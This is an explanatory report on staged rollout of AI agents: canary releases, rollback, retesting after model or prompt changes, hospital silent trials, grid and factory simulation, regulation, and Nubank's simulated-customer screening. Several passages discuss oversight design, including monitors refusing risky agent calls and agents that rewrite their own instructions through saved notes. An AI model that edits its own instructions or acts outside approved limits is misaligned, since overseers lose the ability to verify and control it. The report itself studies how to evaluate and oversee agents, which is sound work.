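Human approval also distorts the evidence for the next stage. Taneja and Weber note that a run of approved actions without errors is partly evidence about the reviewer, who is no longer involved once the agent acts alone. Suppose a refund agent makes 312 proposals, the reviewer stops 12 bad ones, and the other 300 refunds are correct. Customers saw no mistakes, but the agent's failure rate was about 4%. The shop should use the agent's original proposals, including those the reviewer stopped, to decide whether to let it act alone.

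### Canary release and general use

A canary release limits how many customers a mistake can reach before somebody notices. *Deployment* suggests starting with 5% of traffic, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5 to 10% for 24 to 48 hours. At 10,000 sessions a day, 5% is 500 sessions. An agent that fails 1% of the time would make about five mistakes on the first day instead of 100, with an over 99% chance of making at least one. A two-day canary release will probably miss a rarer fault. If the agent fails once in 10,000 sessions, the chance of seeing a failure in that time is only about 10%.

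These percentages suit large websites. At a shop with 30 refunds a day, 5% would be one or two refunds, and collecting 300 would take 200 days. The shop would learn more by having an employee approve all 30 a day for ten days.

A day or two may also be too short to catch refund errors. Customers who are refunded $40 twice seldom complain, so the shop has to compare the agent's refunds with the payment provider's records.

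Ordinary canary releases depend on being able to stop most of the harm by rolling back. If a new web page is broken, the company can send visitors to the old one. If the refund agent pays the wrong customers, sending requests back to employees prevents further wrong payments but doesn't recover the money. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore describes a canary release as sufficient for an agent that only reads and writes summaries, and suggests shadow mode or human approval for one that changes records.

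Following that advice strictly would keep the refund agent under human approval forever. A compromise is to cap the possible loss. If the router allows at most $50 per refund and $1,000 a day in total, the shop can decide whether losing up to $1,000 a day is acceptable.

The same paper requires a stop condition and a person with the authority to stop the release. For refunds, the condition might be a single refund paid twice. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds automatic triggers, such as an unusual mix of tool calls. That trigger would catch an agent that suddenly looked up 50 orders for every refund.

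The shop should select the 5% at random, within whatever limits the grant sets. If employees pass the agent only easy cases, its results will be weak evidence of how it handles hard ones. *Deployment* recommends keeping each conversation with one version of the agent. Otherwise one version could promise a customer $40 and another refuse to pay it. The digital bank Nubank has screened its customer-service agents in simulation before testing them in live trials.

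Zhao and colleagues treat each promotion as reversible, including promotion to general use, and advise tracking how often people override the agent or undo its actions. If unsupported actions increase or the monitored data changes, the agent should return to shadow mode until it qualifies for promotion again.

### Changes that send an agent back to simulation

Test results apply to one version of an agent, meaning a particular combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions. If the shop has 300 clean runs with an old model and ten with a new one, the upper bound on the new model's failure rate is about 26%, based on the ten runs alone. The old runs help only to the extent that the two models behave alike, and the shop doesn't yet know how alike they are.

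A new model can change any of the agent's behaviour, so every action should go back to simulation, though a good agent may then pass through the stages quickly. The shop therefore needs to know when the model changes, but providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AGENT-RISK* that an undeclared change of this kind makes existing logs unrepresentative. Where a provider offers a fixed version, the shop should use it.

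Prompt changes that look minor often have significant effects. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* tested general-purpose additions meant to improve results. They improved some abilities and worsened others, and they affected whether the model kept to a required output format. Adding "be generous with unhappy customers" to soften an agent's tone, for example, might also increase the refunds it gives. The simulated tests should therefore run again after every prompt edit, however small.

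When a tool's format or description changes, only the actions that use that tool or depend on its results return to simulated testing. Contract tests should catch these changes.

When an agent's permissions are widened, only the newly allowed actions need to go through the process again from the start. If the shop raises the refund limit from $50 to $500, order lookups can stay in general use, but the agent has no record yet of handling refunds between $50 and $500. Narrower permissions also need testing, because the agent may do something new after a refusal. Zhao, Xu and colleagues wanted to use logs of 7,200 runs, in which a coding agent's calls always went through, to predict what would happen if a monitor refused risky calls and let the agent try again. They couldn't settle the question for either of two such rules, because the logs contained no refusals.

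The researchers also retested the agent by restoring the sandbox to the moment just before each refusal and rerunning only those cases. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with about half as many calls to the agent. A shop that saves the states of its simulated orders could do the same after a change in permissions.

Some agents change themselves. If the refund agent saves the note "customers with broken lamps always get a full refund" for later use, it has in effect edited its own prompt. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* says an agent shouldn't be able to change itself during a canary release, and that any altered version should normally count as a new candidate. It also recommends recording a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the agent's files, so the shop can confirm that it is using the version it tested.

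Saved notes also complicate rollback. *Deployment* describes teams that restored an agent's old code but not its old memory, and the agent then behaved inconsistently. In the robot simulation by Qin and colleagues, rollback worked in only 79.8% of the cases where a new version went wrong after activation. Teams should rehearse rollback in simulation before they need it.

To catch unannounced changes, the shop can run the same 50 simulated complaints every night. If the agent's failure rate jumped from almost nothing to 5%, one night's runs would have a 92% chance of including at least one failure. If it rose to 1%, the chance would be about 40% each night, so the shop would probably notice within a few days.

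## Practice in hospitals, power systems, factories and IT operations

How closely a team can follow these stages depends on what its connectors control. A shop can install a second copy of its order system for testing, but hospitals and power companies can't duplicate their patients or their grid.

| What the connector reaches | Stand-in for testing | A cautious first live step | What the stand-in leaves out |
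|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Record server with disguised patient histories | Silent trial on live patients' data | How a patient responds to an order |
| Power grid | Simulator that calculates the flow through each line | Advice to operators, based on exported data | Equipment that departs from its specification |
| Factory machinery | Digital twin, sometimes with a real controller attached | Advice to operators, based on exported data | Wear, and people near the machine |
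| Cloud servers | Running copy of the service with faults added | Diagnosis with read-only access | Real customers and their traffic |

### Simulated patient records

An agent in a hospital's record system can look up lab results, record measurements and order drugs. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated record system for testing such agents. It uses FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records that most commercial systems support, so a developer could later connect the same agent to a real hospital's records. The simulated server has no security features, and the researchers warn against using it in production.

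The simulated patients are more realistic than most invented customers. Jiang and colleagues took about 785,000 records of 100 patients from a Stanford research database that had no names and had shifted dates. They then added invented names, addresses and record numbers in the hospital's usual format. Two doctors wrote 300 tasks for the agent. In one type, it checks a patient's potassium level and, if the level is low, orders 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 that the level is below 3.5, so a patient at 3.1 should get 40 units.

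Only lookups reach the simulated server. When the agent places an order, the test software checks only that the format is readable, then reports success. A separate program grades the order's contents afterwards. Jiang and colleagues chose this design because the server takes about 90 seconds to start, so restarting it before each of the 300 tasks would have added seven and a half hours per model.

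The benchmark answers every order with a canned reply and doesn't add the order to the record, so a careful agent that looks up its own order finds nothing and may order the drug again. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of whether an agent can write a correct order, but a poor test of what the agent does next.

*PhysicianBench* (2026) fixes this by checking the patient record that the agent's actions produce. Its tasks are also longer. They come from real consultations, and a separate panel of physicians validated them. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tests only reading, with 2,931 questions from clinicians about patient records. Some questions have no relevant record, so the agent has to recognise when there is nothing to find. This benchmark would suit a hospital that plans to give its agent read-only access.

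In the original MedAgentBench tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had the highest overall score, at 69.67%. It completed 85.33% of the lookup tasks but only 54% of the tasks that required an action. Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at actions (71.33%) than lookups (52.67%). These models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But a hospital that chose the model with the highest overall score would have got one that was worse than Gemini at placing orders, which is a good reason to set separate targets for lookups and actions.

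According to *Medmarks* (2026), a later version of the benchmark added tools for calculation and formatting, and a memory that gains new instructions after each failure. That memory makes the scores harder to interpret. *PhysicianBench* notes that the 300 tasks come from only ten templates, so an instruction learned from one failure could fix dozens of similar tasks. A hospital may well want its agent to learn local procedures this way in simulation, but it would then need new types of task to test how the agent handles unfamiliar work.

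Differences in local procedures also limit how well a result from one hospital applies to another. Hospitals use different codes for the same medical test and prefer different drugs. MedAgentBench gives the agent this information with each task, but in a live system the hospital's administrators would maintain it. Passing with Stanford's codes therefore doesn't show that an agent would pass with another hospital's, and a wrong code could order the wrong test without triggering an error.

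### Silent trials

Hospitals call their version of shadow mode a silent trial. The system runs on live patient data, but clinicians don't see its output, so it can't affect care. The main findings come from models that make a single prediction. These models are simpler than agents, but the faults found in them would also affect an agent that used the same data.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The model's AUC is the probability that it rates a random infant with a blockage as higher-risk than a random one without. The AUC fell from 0.90 in earlier tests to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance.

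The researchers found that the new data differed from the old in three ways: the infants' ages, the ratio of left to right kidneys among the blocked ones, and the format of the images. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of silent-trial data. They also learned that patients knew little about how the model would be used in their care, and designed its interface with this in mind.

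Like the payment provider's switch from dollars to cents, the change in image format triggered no error message, and the model still gave an answer. A contract test might have caught the format change, but no test of the connector would have shown that the patients themselves were different.

Silent trials can also reveal mistakes in how developers selected their test cases. *DEPLOYR*, a system for running prediction models inside hospital records, gives the example of leaving out past patients for a reason that only became known later. For instance, a developer might test a model on old admissions but drop everyone who went home within a day. The live model has to make predictions for those patients too, because nobody can identify them at admission. A silent trial also checks that the data links work, because it runs in the environment where the hospital will use the model.

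How long a trial needs to be depends on the number of patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run at GOSH, a London children's hospital, with 1,052 admissions, or about 175 a month. If a model were right 80% of the time, its measured monthly accuracy would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a small decline could easily go unnoticed for months.

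Practice varies a lot between hospitals. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* examined groups that had introduced models to predict when adult patients would deteriorate. It found that 71% had run silent or similar evaluations, which lasted from two weeks to ten months. Half had run small clinical trials, in which the model could affect care.

All the groups that reported lower mortality had run small clinical trials, and 75% of them had run silent evaluations, compared with 71% of all groups. That difference is too small to suggest that silent evaluation lowered mortality. The link between clinical trials and lower mortality could simply mean that better-organised hospitals run more trials. The evidence for silent evaluations is the faults they have exposed, and there is still no formal guidance on how to run one, according to research cited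 in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

A silent trial in a hospital also carries a risk that a shop doesn't face, because no doctor sees the warning even when the model correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate that night. Withholding warnings is easy to justify early in a trial, when the model may be no better than chance. It becomes harder to justify as good results accumulate, so a hospital should decide in advance what result would end the trial.

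### Power grids and factories

In power systems and factories, connectors link agents to operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. A simulated connector therefore has to imitate the equipment's physical behavior as well as the software.

For example, suppose three identical lines carry 240 megawatts to a town, 80 each, and each line can safely carry 100. An agent switches one off for maintenance. The other two now carry 120 each, automatic protection disconnects them, and the town loses power. A canned reply would show only that the first line was off. A grid simulator recalculates the flow through every line after each action, so the agent's mistake would show up as a simulated blackout.

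A digital twin is a running model of one plant, which engineers update with readings from the plant's sensors. Tests on it can mislead when the real equipment no longer behaves as modelled. Suppose the twin's valve shuts two seconds after the command, but after ten years of use the real valve takes eight. If the valve feeds a tank at 50 litres a second until it shuts, the real tank receives 300 litres more than the simulated one. An agent that fills the simulated tank to within 100 litres of the top would pass every simulated test but overflow the real tank by at least 200 litres.

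In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers replace part of the simulation with real equipment, such as a real controller connected to a simulated plant. This would show how quickly the controller reacts, but the test would not reveal the flood because the valve would still be simulated.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most specific official guidance on such tests. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight partner agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries. Section 3.3 recommends that operators start on infrastructure built for testing, where crude simulations are useful because they are fast. Operators should then test on more realistic systems outside production, including hardware-in-the-loop setups. They should move the AI system into production, for further testing, only after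 they have tested it sufficiently elsewhere.

The guidance doesn't define "sufficient". Section 2.4 is also weaker than section 3.3, since it only recommends considering test infrastructure "if possible". Operators should avoid exposing production data in test systems, which makes a realistic simulation harder to build. They may need to disguise the data first, as with the patient data in the Stanford database.

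CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop (section 2.4) and explains that problems can escalate before operators notice them (section 4.1). If an AI system changes the instructions that run the equipment, CISA recommends adding points where a person has to step in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold. It is stricter about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment.

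If an employee needs 20 seconds to read a request, an agent that must wait for human approval can't respond in time to a fault that spreads in two seconds. Conventional protection has to handle those faults, and the agent should have no connector that can override that protection.

Disconnecting an agent is also harder to do safely when it controls industrial equipment. Turning off a refund connector stops refunds and does little other harm, but if somebody revokes an agent's access to a furnace halfway through a heating cycle, something else must take control. CISA therefore recommends a failsafe that returns the process to ordinary automation or manual control. A plant should test this handover in simulation too, including at moments when it would be difficult.

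CISA's preferred network design comes close to keeping production connectors off. The plant sends data out to the AI system, which has no standing access back into the plant's network. The guidance's example is a model that reads equipment data and recommends when to schedule maintenance. If such a model recommended something dangerous, an engineer would still have to act on the advice, because the model would have no route to the machine.

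This protection fails if the equipment comes with AI built in, as some devices now do. These devices may also need an internet connection to work. Section 2.3 therefore advises operators to agree with suppliers on when AI features can be enabled or disabled, and to keep control over turning them on and off. It doesn't ask suppliers to deliver equipment with those features disabled.

### IT operations

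Agents in IT operations diagnose and repair online services. Because these services are software, a team can run a working copy of the system that the connector controls. The benchmarks AIOpsLab and ITBench inject faults into a running copy of a cloud system and test how an agent handles them. Since the testers chose the fault, they know the correct diagnosis, which they often wouldn't know in a real outage.

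Grading a repair is harder than grading a diagnosis. Suppose a program slowly uses up its server's memory and crashes every hour. If an agent restarts the server, the alarm clears, and a grader that checks five minutes later will count the fault as repaired. To catch this, the test must run for more than an hour or check whether the agent fixed the program.

The copy also has no customers, so a restart there disrupts no one, while a restart on a live shopping site might interrupt 2,000 purchases. To measure this disruption, a team can add simulated traffic to the copy and count the failed requests. An agent that restarts everything then scores worse than one that restarts a single program.

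### What general rules require

None of the official texts on this subject requires live connectors to be off by default. The CISA guidance is voluntary, and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), only makes recommendations. The EU AI Act is binding, but its testing rules cover only AI systems it classes as high-risk, and they don't apply yet.

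| Text | Testing before live use | Closest it comes to "off by default" |
|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | Sufficient testing outside production first (section 3.3) | No standing access into the plant's network (sections 2.4 and 4.1) |
| Singapore's framework | Tests in real or realistic environments (section 2.3.2) | No write access to sensitive databases unless strictly required (section 2.3.1) |
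| EU AI Act | Tests before sale or first use, against thresholds set in advance (Article 9(8)) | Approval for tests in real-world conditions (Article 60(4)) |

Section 2.3.2 of Singapore's framework recommends a test environment that matches production as closely as possible, including its tools and outside services. It also advises organisations to weigh this realism against the risk of giving agents early access to tools that affect the real world. It gives no rule for striking that balance, but a good simulated connector makes the choice easier.

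The framework's other sections would lead to much the same setup for the refund agent as the stages described earlier. Section 2.1.2 recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs. Section 2.2.2 suggests human approval for irreversible actions such as payments and sent messages, which would cover both of the refund agent's writes. Section 2.3.3 recommends a gradual rollout, for instance starting with experienced users or lower-risk internal systems.

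These provisions come from the January 2026 version. In May, IMDA added practices and case studies on topics like multi-agent systems and third-party agents (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by AGORA, a database of AI laws, exempts testing done before an AI system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Under the Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, real-world testing takes place outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A developer can therefore test an agent on simulated connectors before release without coming under the Act, although other EU laws still apply. A silent trial on live patient data is less clear, but it probably counts as real-world testing, since the patients and their records are real.

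The main duty to test is in the European Commission's *Article 9*. Providers must test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. The Act doesn't specify the numbers. A company could choose a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, which would take about 300 runs without a failure under the rule of three. Setting the threshold first prevents a company from seeing a 3% failure rate and then deciding that 3% is acceptable.

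Article 9 doesn't require providers to run simulated tests, either at all or before the real-world tests that paragraph 7 allows. A company that runs real-world tests outside a regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing programme run by the authorities) must follow Article 60. It must submit a plan to the national authority and get approval. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. The company must also protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal.

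If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law doesn't allow approval by silence. This permission fails open, so if the authority is busy, a risky test could go ahead without anyone having read the plan.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the scope for live tests. Article 60 had covered only stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. It now also covers AI in many regulated products, including medical devices.

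Factories come under separate rules because the Omnibus moved machinery into a group of products regulated mainly by sector laws (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). For this group, the new *Article 60a* lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests. A factory-robot maker could therefore be free to test in one country but not in another.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk can depend more on its stated purpose than on what its connectors can do. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine how AI in products and infrastructure is classified. A system intended only for automation or better performance no longer counts as one. An agent that a power company uses to cut costs might fall outside the high-risk rules, even if its connector could black out a town.

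The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives both new dates. Critical infrastructure belongs to the stand-alone group, as the National Law Review notes. Until December 2027, Article 9 does not require a European power company that builds its own agent and connects it to live switches to test it first, though other laws may.

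## Customer-service agents in simulation and in live use

In customer service, a company can compare simulated and live results fairly directly. For the live results, it gives some customers the new agent and others the old one, and counts how many in each group get their problem solved. Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, has published both kinds of result for its support chat in Brazil. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the bank's agents. Card Delivery helped customers who were waiting for a bank card, and its successor, Card Management, handles more kinds of card requests.

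In live trials, Card Management handled more cases without a human than Card Delivery did, and it handled even more after a change of model. These trials provide less evidence about the simulation that preceded them. Other studies gave people and simulated customers the same tasks and found large differences in their behaviour.

### How Nubank screens a new version

Nubank uses Snowglobe, a simulator made by Guardrails AI. Snowglobe starts from a description of the agent and its tools, and can also use past conversations. Its language models then generate customers, each with a goal, a writing style and some account data, who reply to each of the agent's messages. When the agent calls a tool that could change something, Snowglobe intercepts the call and a model generates the result. Tools that only fetch information, such as help articles, can stay live. Snowglobe keeps no database behind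 the generated results, so it has the weakness of model-written tools described earlier.

The developers screen each proposed change in five steps:

1. Simulate conversations with the current version and keep them as the baseline.
2. State what the change should improve, and what result would justify a live trial.
3. Simulate the changed version with the same simulator settings.
4. Score both sets of conversations with the same checks.
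5. If the result meets the standard from step 2, allow a live trial. Otherwise revise the change and compare it with the same baseline again.

Because the baseline stays fixed until a new version replaces the current one, the tenth candidate faces the same comparison as the first.

For Card Management, the developers wanted the agent to make fewer unnecessary transfers to a human. A language model read the simulated conversations and judged whether each transfer was necessary.

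| Card Management version | Unnecessary transfers in simulation |
|---|---|
| 1: prompts and tools carried over from Card Delivery | 22.4% |
| 2: version 1 with a revised prompt and tool rules | 34.0% |
| 3: version 1 with a different software structure | 28.8% |
| 4: version 3 with a revised prompt and tool rules | 34.0% |
| 5: the original structure, with a prompt revised using simulated examples | 16.0% |

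Three of the four revisions did worse than the starting point, which suggests the developers' judgement was a poor guide. The fifth did better by 6.4 percentage points, but its prompt came partly from simulated examples, so some of that improvement may come from fitting Snowglobe's customers rather than the bank's.

Simulation also revealed plain faults, such as failed tool calls and a model server that lacked the software for recognising tool calls. The simulated customers do not have to be realistic to reveal such faults. A batch of 100 conversations took under ten minutes on average, so a developer could check for them several times a day.

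### Simulated customers compared with real ones

Alcobaça and colleagues checked the simulator against four versions of Card Delivery that had already served customers. They compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each version.

The simulated customers wrote far more than the real ones. In 89.0% of real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. The median was 19 words for real customers and 111 for simulated ones. Real customers sent a median of three messages, and simulated ones sent six.

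Seven experts then read 100 conversations, half of them simulated, without seeing the tool calls. They correctly identified 84% of the real conversations and 70% of the simulated ones. The 15 simulations they mistook for real are weak evidence of realism, because a word count would have done better. In the larger sample, classifying every conversation with more than 50 customer words as simulated would correctly identify 89.0% of the real conversations and 77.6% of the simulated ones.

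For screening, it matters more whether the simulator ranks versions correctly. A language model applied five pass-or-fail checks to every conversation, such as whether the agent had mishandled a card replacement and whether its answers were concise. The table gives the average failure rate. The last column comes from a much simpler simulator, in which one model played the customer and another invented the tool results, each working from an ordinary prompt.

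| Card Delivery version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe's scores correlate with the real ones at r = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match and 0 is no linear relation. Version 4 is the best and version 2 the worst in both sets of scores, while versions 1 and 3 swap places. The simple simulator's scores correlate with the real ones at −0.09, and the best live version ranks last. A company that only tells a model to act like a customer should therefore check the resulting ranking before trusting it.

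Four versions are very few for a correlation. Two unrelated sets of four scores would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about 26% of the time. Four of the 24 possible orderings match the live ranking at least as well as Snowglobe's did, so a random ranking would do as well one time in six.

The simulation matched live results less closely on the sizes of the differences than on the ranking. Version 2 was 2.9 points worse than version 1 with real customers but 22.5 points worse in simulation. Version 3 was 4.5 points better than version 1 with real customers, but this improvement did not appear in simulation. Still, each of the three successive updates moved the score in the same direction in both settings, and developers usually compare a new version with the one before it.

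Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, also found exaggerated effects. They compared simulated customers with the results of 67 past marketing trials, and an off-the-shelf model systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Calibrating the simulation on data from before each trial corrected much of the error. Without such a correction, it seems best to use a simulated result only as evidence about the direction of a change, not its size.

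The correlation also compares one model's judgments of real conversations with its judgments of simulated ones. Nubank had earlier calibrated the checks against human reviewers, as *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rabachini and colleagues, 2026) describes. But a version of the agent could pass all five checks more often without making customers happier.

### The live trials

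Nubank tested customers' reactions in two A/B tests, live trials in which some customers get the new version and others get the old one. The first compared Card Management with Card Delivery. The new agent's self-service rate was 4.90 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 5.71). This rate is the share of sessions where the agent completed the case and the customer didn't ask for a human.

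Customer satisfaction was 36.69 points higher on a scale from −100 to 100. After the chat, customers say how likely they are to recommend the service, and the score is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics. A rise of 37 points could mean, for example, going from 40% enthusiasts and 40% critics to 58% and 21%. The comparison used about 2,000 survey answers.

Before the second trial, the developers looked for a new model to run Card Management. They simulated more than 16,000 conversations with 29 configurations of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, though it was not the best on every check. It left 22.6% of simulated conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6% for the existing model, GPT-5.2. But it failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. The developers reduced those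 failures by revising the prompt before the trial.

Self-service rose by another 8.82 points, and the 95th-percentile response time fell by 25%. Satisfaction was 1.21 points lower, which is within the margin of error. The satisfaction result matters because a company can raise self-service by making a human harder to reach, which customers would probably have rated poorly in the survey.

### What the screening contributed

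The confidence intervals are narrow, so each new version almost certainly outperformed the old one on self-service. It is much less clear how much of the gain came from simulation.

The first trial compared two agents with different jobs. If 5% of customers wanted something that only Card Management could do, and it solved every such case, self-service would rise by five points even with the two agents equally good at everything else. The agents may also have run on different models. Card Management used GPT-5.2, as did the latest version of Card Delivery, but earlier versions of Card Delivery used GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.1, and Alcobaça and colleagues don't say which version was in the trial. In the second trial, the prompt changed along with the model.

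A more informative trial would have compared versions 1 and 5 of Card Management, which cover the same requests with the same model. Simulation was the reason for choosing one over the other. The study reports no live test of version 1 or of the three versions that did worse in simulation, so it is unknown whether the screening kept bad versions away from customers or rejected good ones.

Two successes out of two are weak evidence that the screen works, because no rejected version was tested on customers. If half of all proposed changes would have helped, a screen that chose at random would have picked two helpful ones a quarter of the time. A bank could test the screen by giving a rejected version to a small share of customers, provided that the version's fault was harmless. Version 2 would have been a good candidate because an unnecessary transfer to a human takes some staff time, but a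 version that sent cards to the wrong address would be too risky to test this way.

The authors' commercial interest is another reason for care. Two of the 16 work for Guardrails AI, and the rest work for Nubank, the bank that built the agents. The paper reports that development became 4.8 times faster, going from 21.2 days per version for Card Delivery to 4.4 for Card Management. But the second agent started with the first one's prompts and tools, and most of its versions apparently never had to go live. Rajpal and Gupta (2026), one author from each company, advertised a speed-up of 20 times in their talk *Simulation-Maxxing*.

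Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that because their method replaces the tools, it can't test the behaviour of the bank's own systems, their delays, lasting data or side effects. For example, to find out whether a lost confirmation leads the agent to order a second card, the bank would need a simulated connector that keeps a record of orders.

### People and simulated customers on the same tasks

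Nubank's real and simulated customers had different problems, which may explain some of the difference in their behaviour. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, removed the difference in problems by using τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. Each task comes with instructions for the customer, and a program scores the agent by comparing the final database with the correct one.

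The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers, with three people per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The people and the models all interacted with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%.

The study also averages six measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100, into an index of how closely a simulated customer resembles people. Four concern behaviour: style, how customers share information, how they clarify things, and how they react to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rates at each level of difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings that people and models gave the agent afterwards.

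For each behaviour, the score is twice the smaller of the model's and people's rates, divided by the sum of the two rates, times 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so it would score 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48, for politeness. On the full index, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

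One shop task involved returning an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if the customer had it, the order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", hit an authentication error and had to try again. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered all three points in full sentences, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. It finished in three turns, compared with eight for the person.

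The 14-point gap between people and the most generous simulator may overstate the problem somewhat, because the participants were acting. A participant who misreads the instructions and asks to exchange the wrong suitcase can make the agent fail, whereas a real customer knows which suitcase they own. The researchers used a language model to filter out poor role-playing, but it missed some cases and wrongly flagged others.

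The scoring program's success labels are also questionable. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes. Replacing the human raters with a model wouldn't fix this. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did, by 18% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

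### How a cooperative customer can inflate the score

A helpful simulated customer can inflate an agent's score by doing part of its job. Suppose a real customer writes only "my lamp came broken". The refund agent has to ask who the customer is, find the right order and ask whether they want a refund or a replacement. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets all three right about 86% of the time. If it then handles the refund correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds about 77% of the time overall. When a simulated customer puts everything in the first message, the same agent skips those three steps and scores 90%.

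A simulated customer's cooperation can also help the agent later in the conversation. In one τ-bench task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person playing the customer repeated "Wrong reservation" and explained nothing, while GPT-4o, in the same role, apologised and asked for help finding the right one. A simulated customer who is too agreeable may also accept a partial solution, so the agent never has to handle a complaint.

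Early disclosure seems to matter less than this plausible explanation implies. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested one agent, based on GPT-5.5, with seven different models playing the customer. Changing only the customer model moved the agent's average score between 64.4% and 79.6%. The customers' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, against their instructions. The agent's success rate was on average 4.3 percentage points lower in those conversations, but the direction of the effect varied by model and task.

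A strong agent may already be good at asking questions, so it would gain little from a simulated customer who answers them early. But the test still shows the developer less of how the agent gathers information, because in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer gave too much away.

Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse. When simulated customers abandoned their goal, for instance by giving up early, the agent's success rate fell by about 51 points. In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer that keeps an explicit list of its remaining goals. With the largest model they tried, this customer followed its instructions better than an ordinary simulated customer on both shop and airline tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4% on shop tasks but fell from 47.2% to 42.4% on airline tasks.

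Simulation may overstate an agent's success on easier tasks and understate it on harder ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted shop tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded with simulated customers, then tested the same tasks with human participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent succeeded with 39.0% of American participants. On tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8%. Part of the second result may be due to chance, because an agent can fail all five simulated runs of a task through bad luck. The study also used only three tasks at each level of simulated success.

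Averages can also hide differences between customers. In the same study, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were also less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first. A shop that tests only with the customer a model simulates by default could launch an agent that serves some customers noticeably worse without knowing it.

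If simulated customers raise every version's success rate by the same amount, a developer can still tell which version is better. But the simulation will miss a difference in a skill that the simulated customers make unnecessary. Suppose one version asks for a missing order number and the other guesses. With simulated customers who always supply the number, both might succeed 95% of the time. With real customers, who sometimes leave it out, the first might drop to 93% and the second to 80%.

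Nubank's simulated customers write six times as many words as real ones, which could easily hide such a difference. The bank also could not correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount, because Snowglobe made two versions of Card Delivery look better than they did in real use, one look much worse and one look about the same.

### Customers modelled on real people

Telling a model to behave more like a person doesn't work reliably. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, using courteous words in 28% of messages instead of 44%, compared with 11% for people. But it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tried this on only 50 tasks, and a better prompt may exist.

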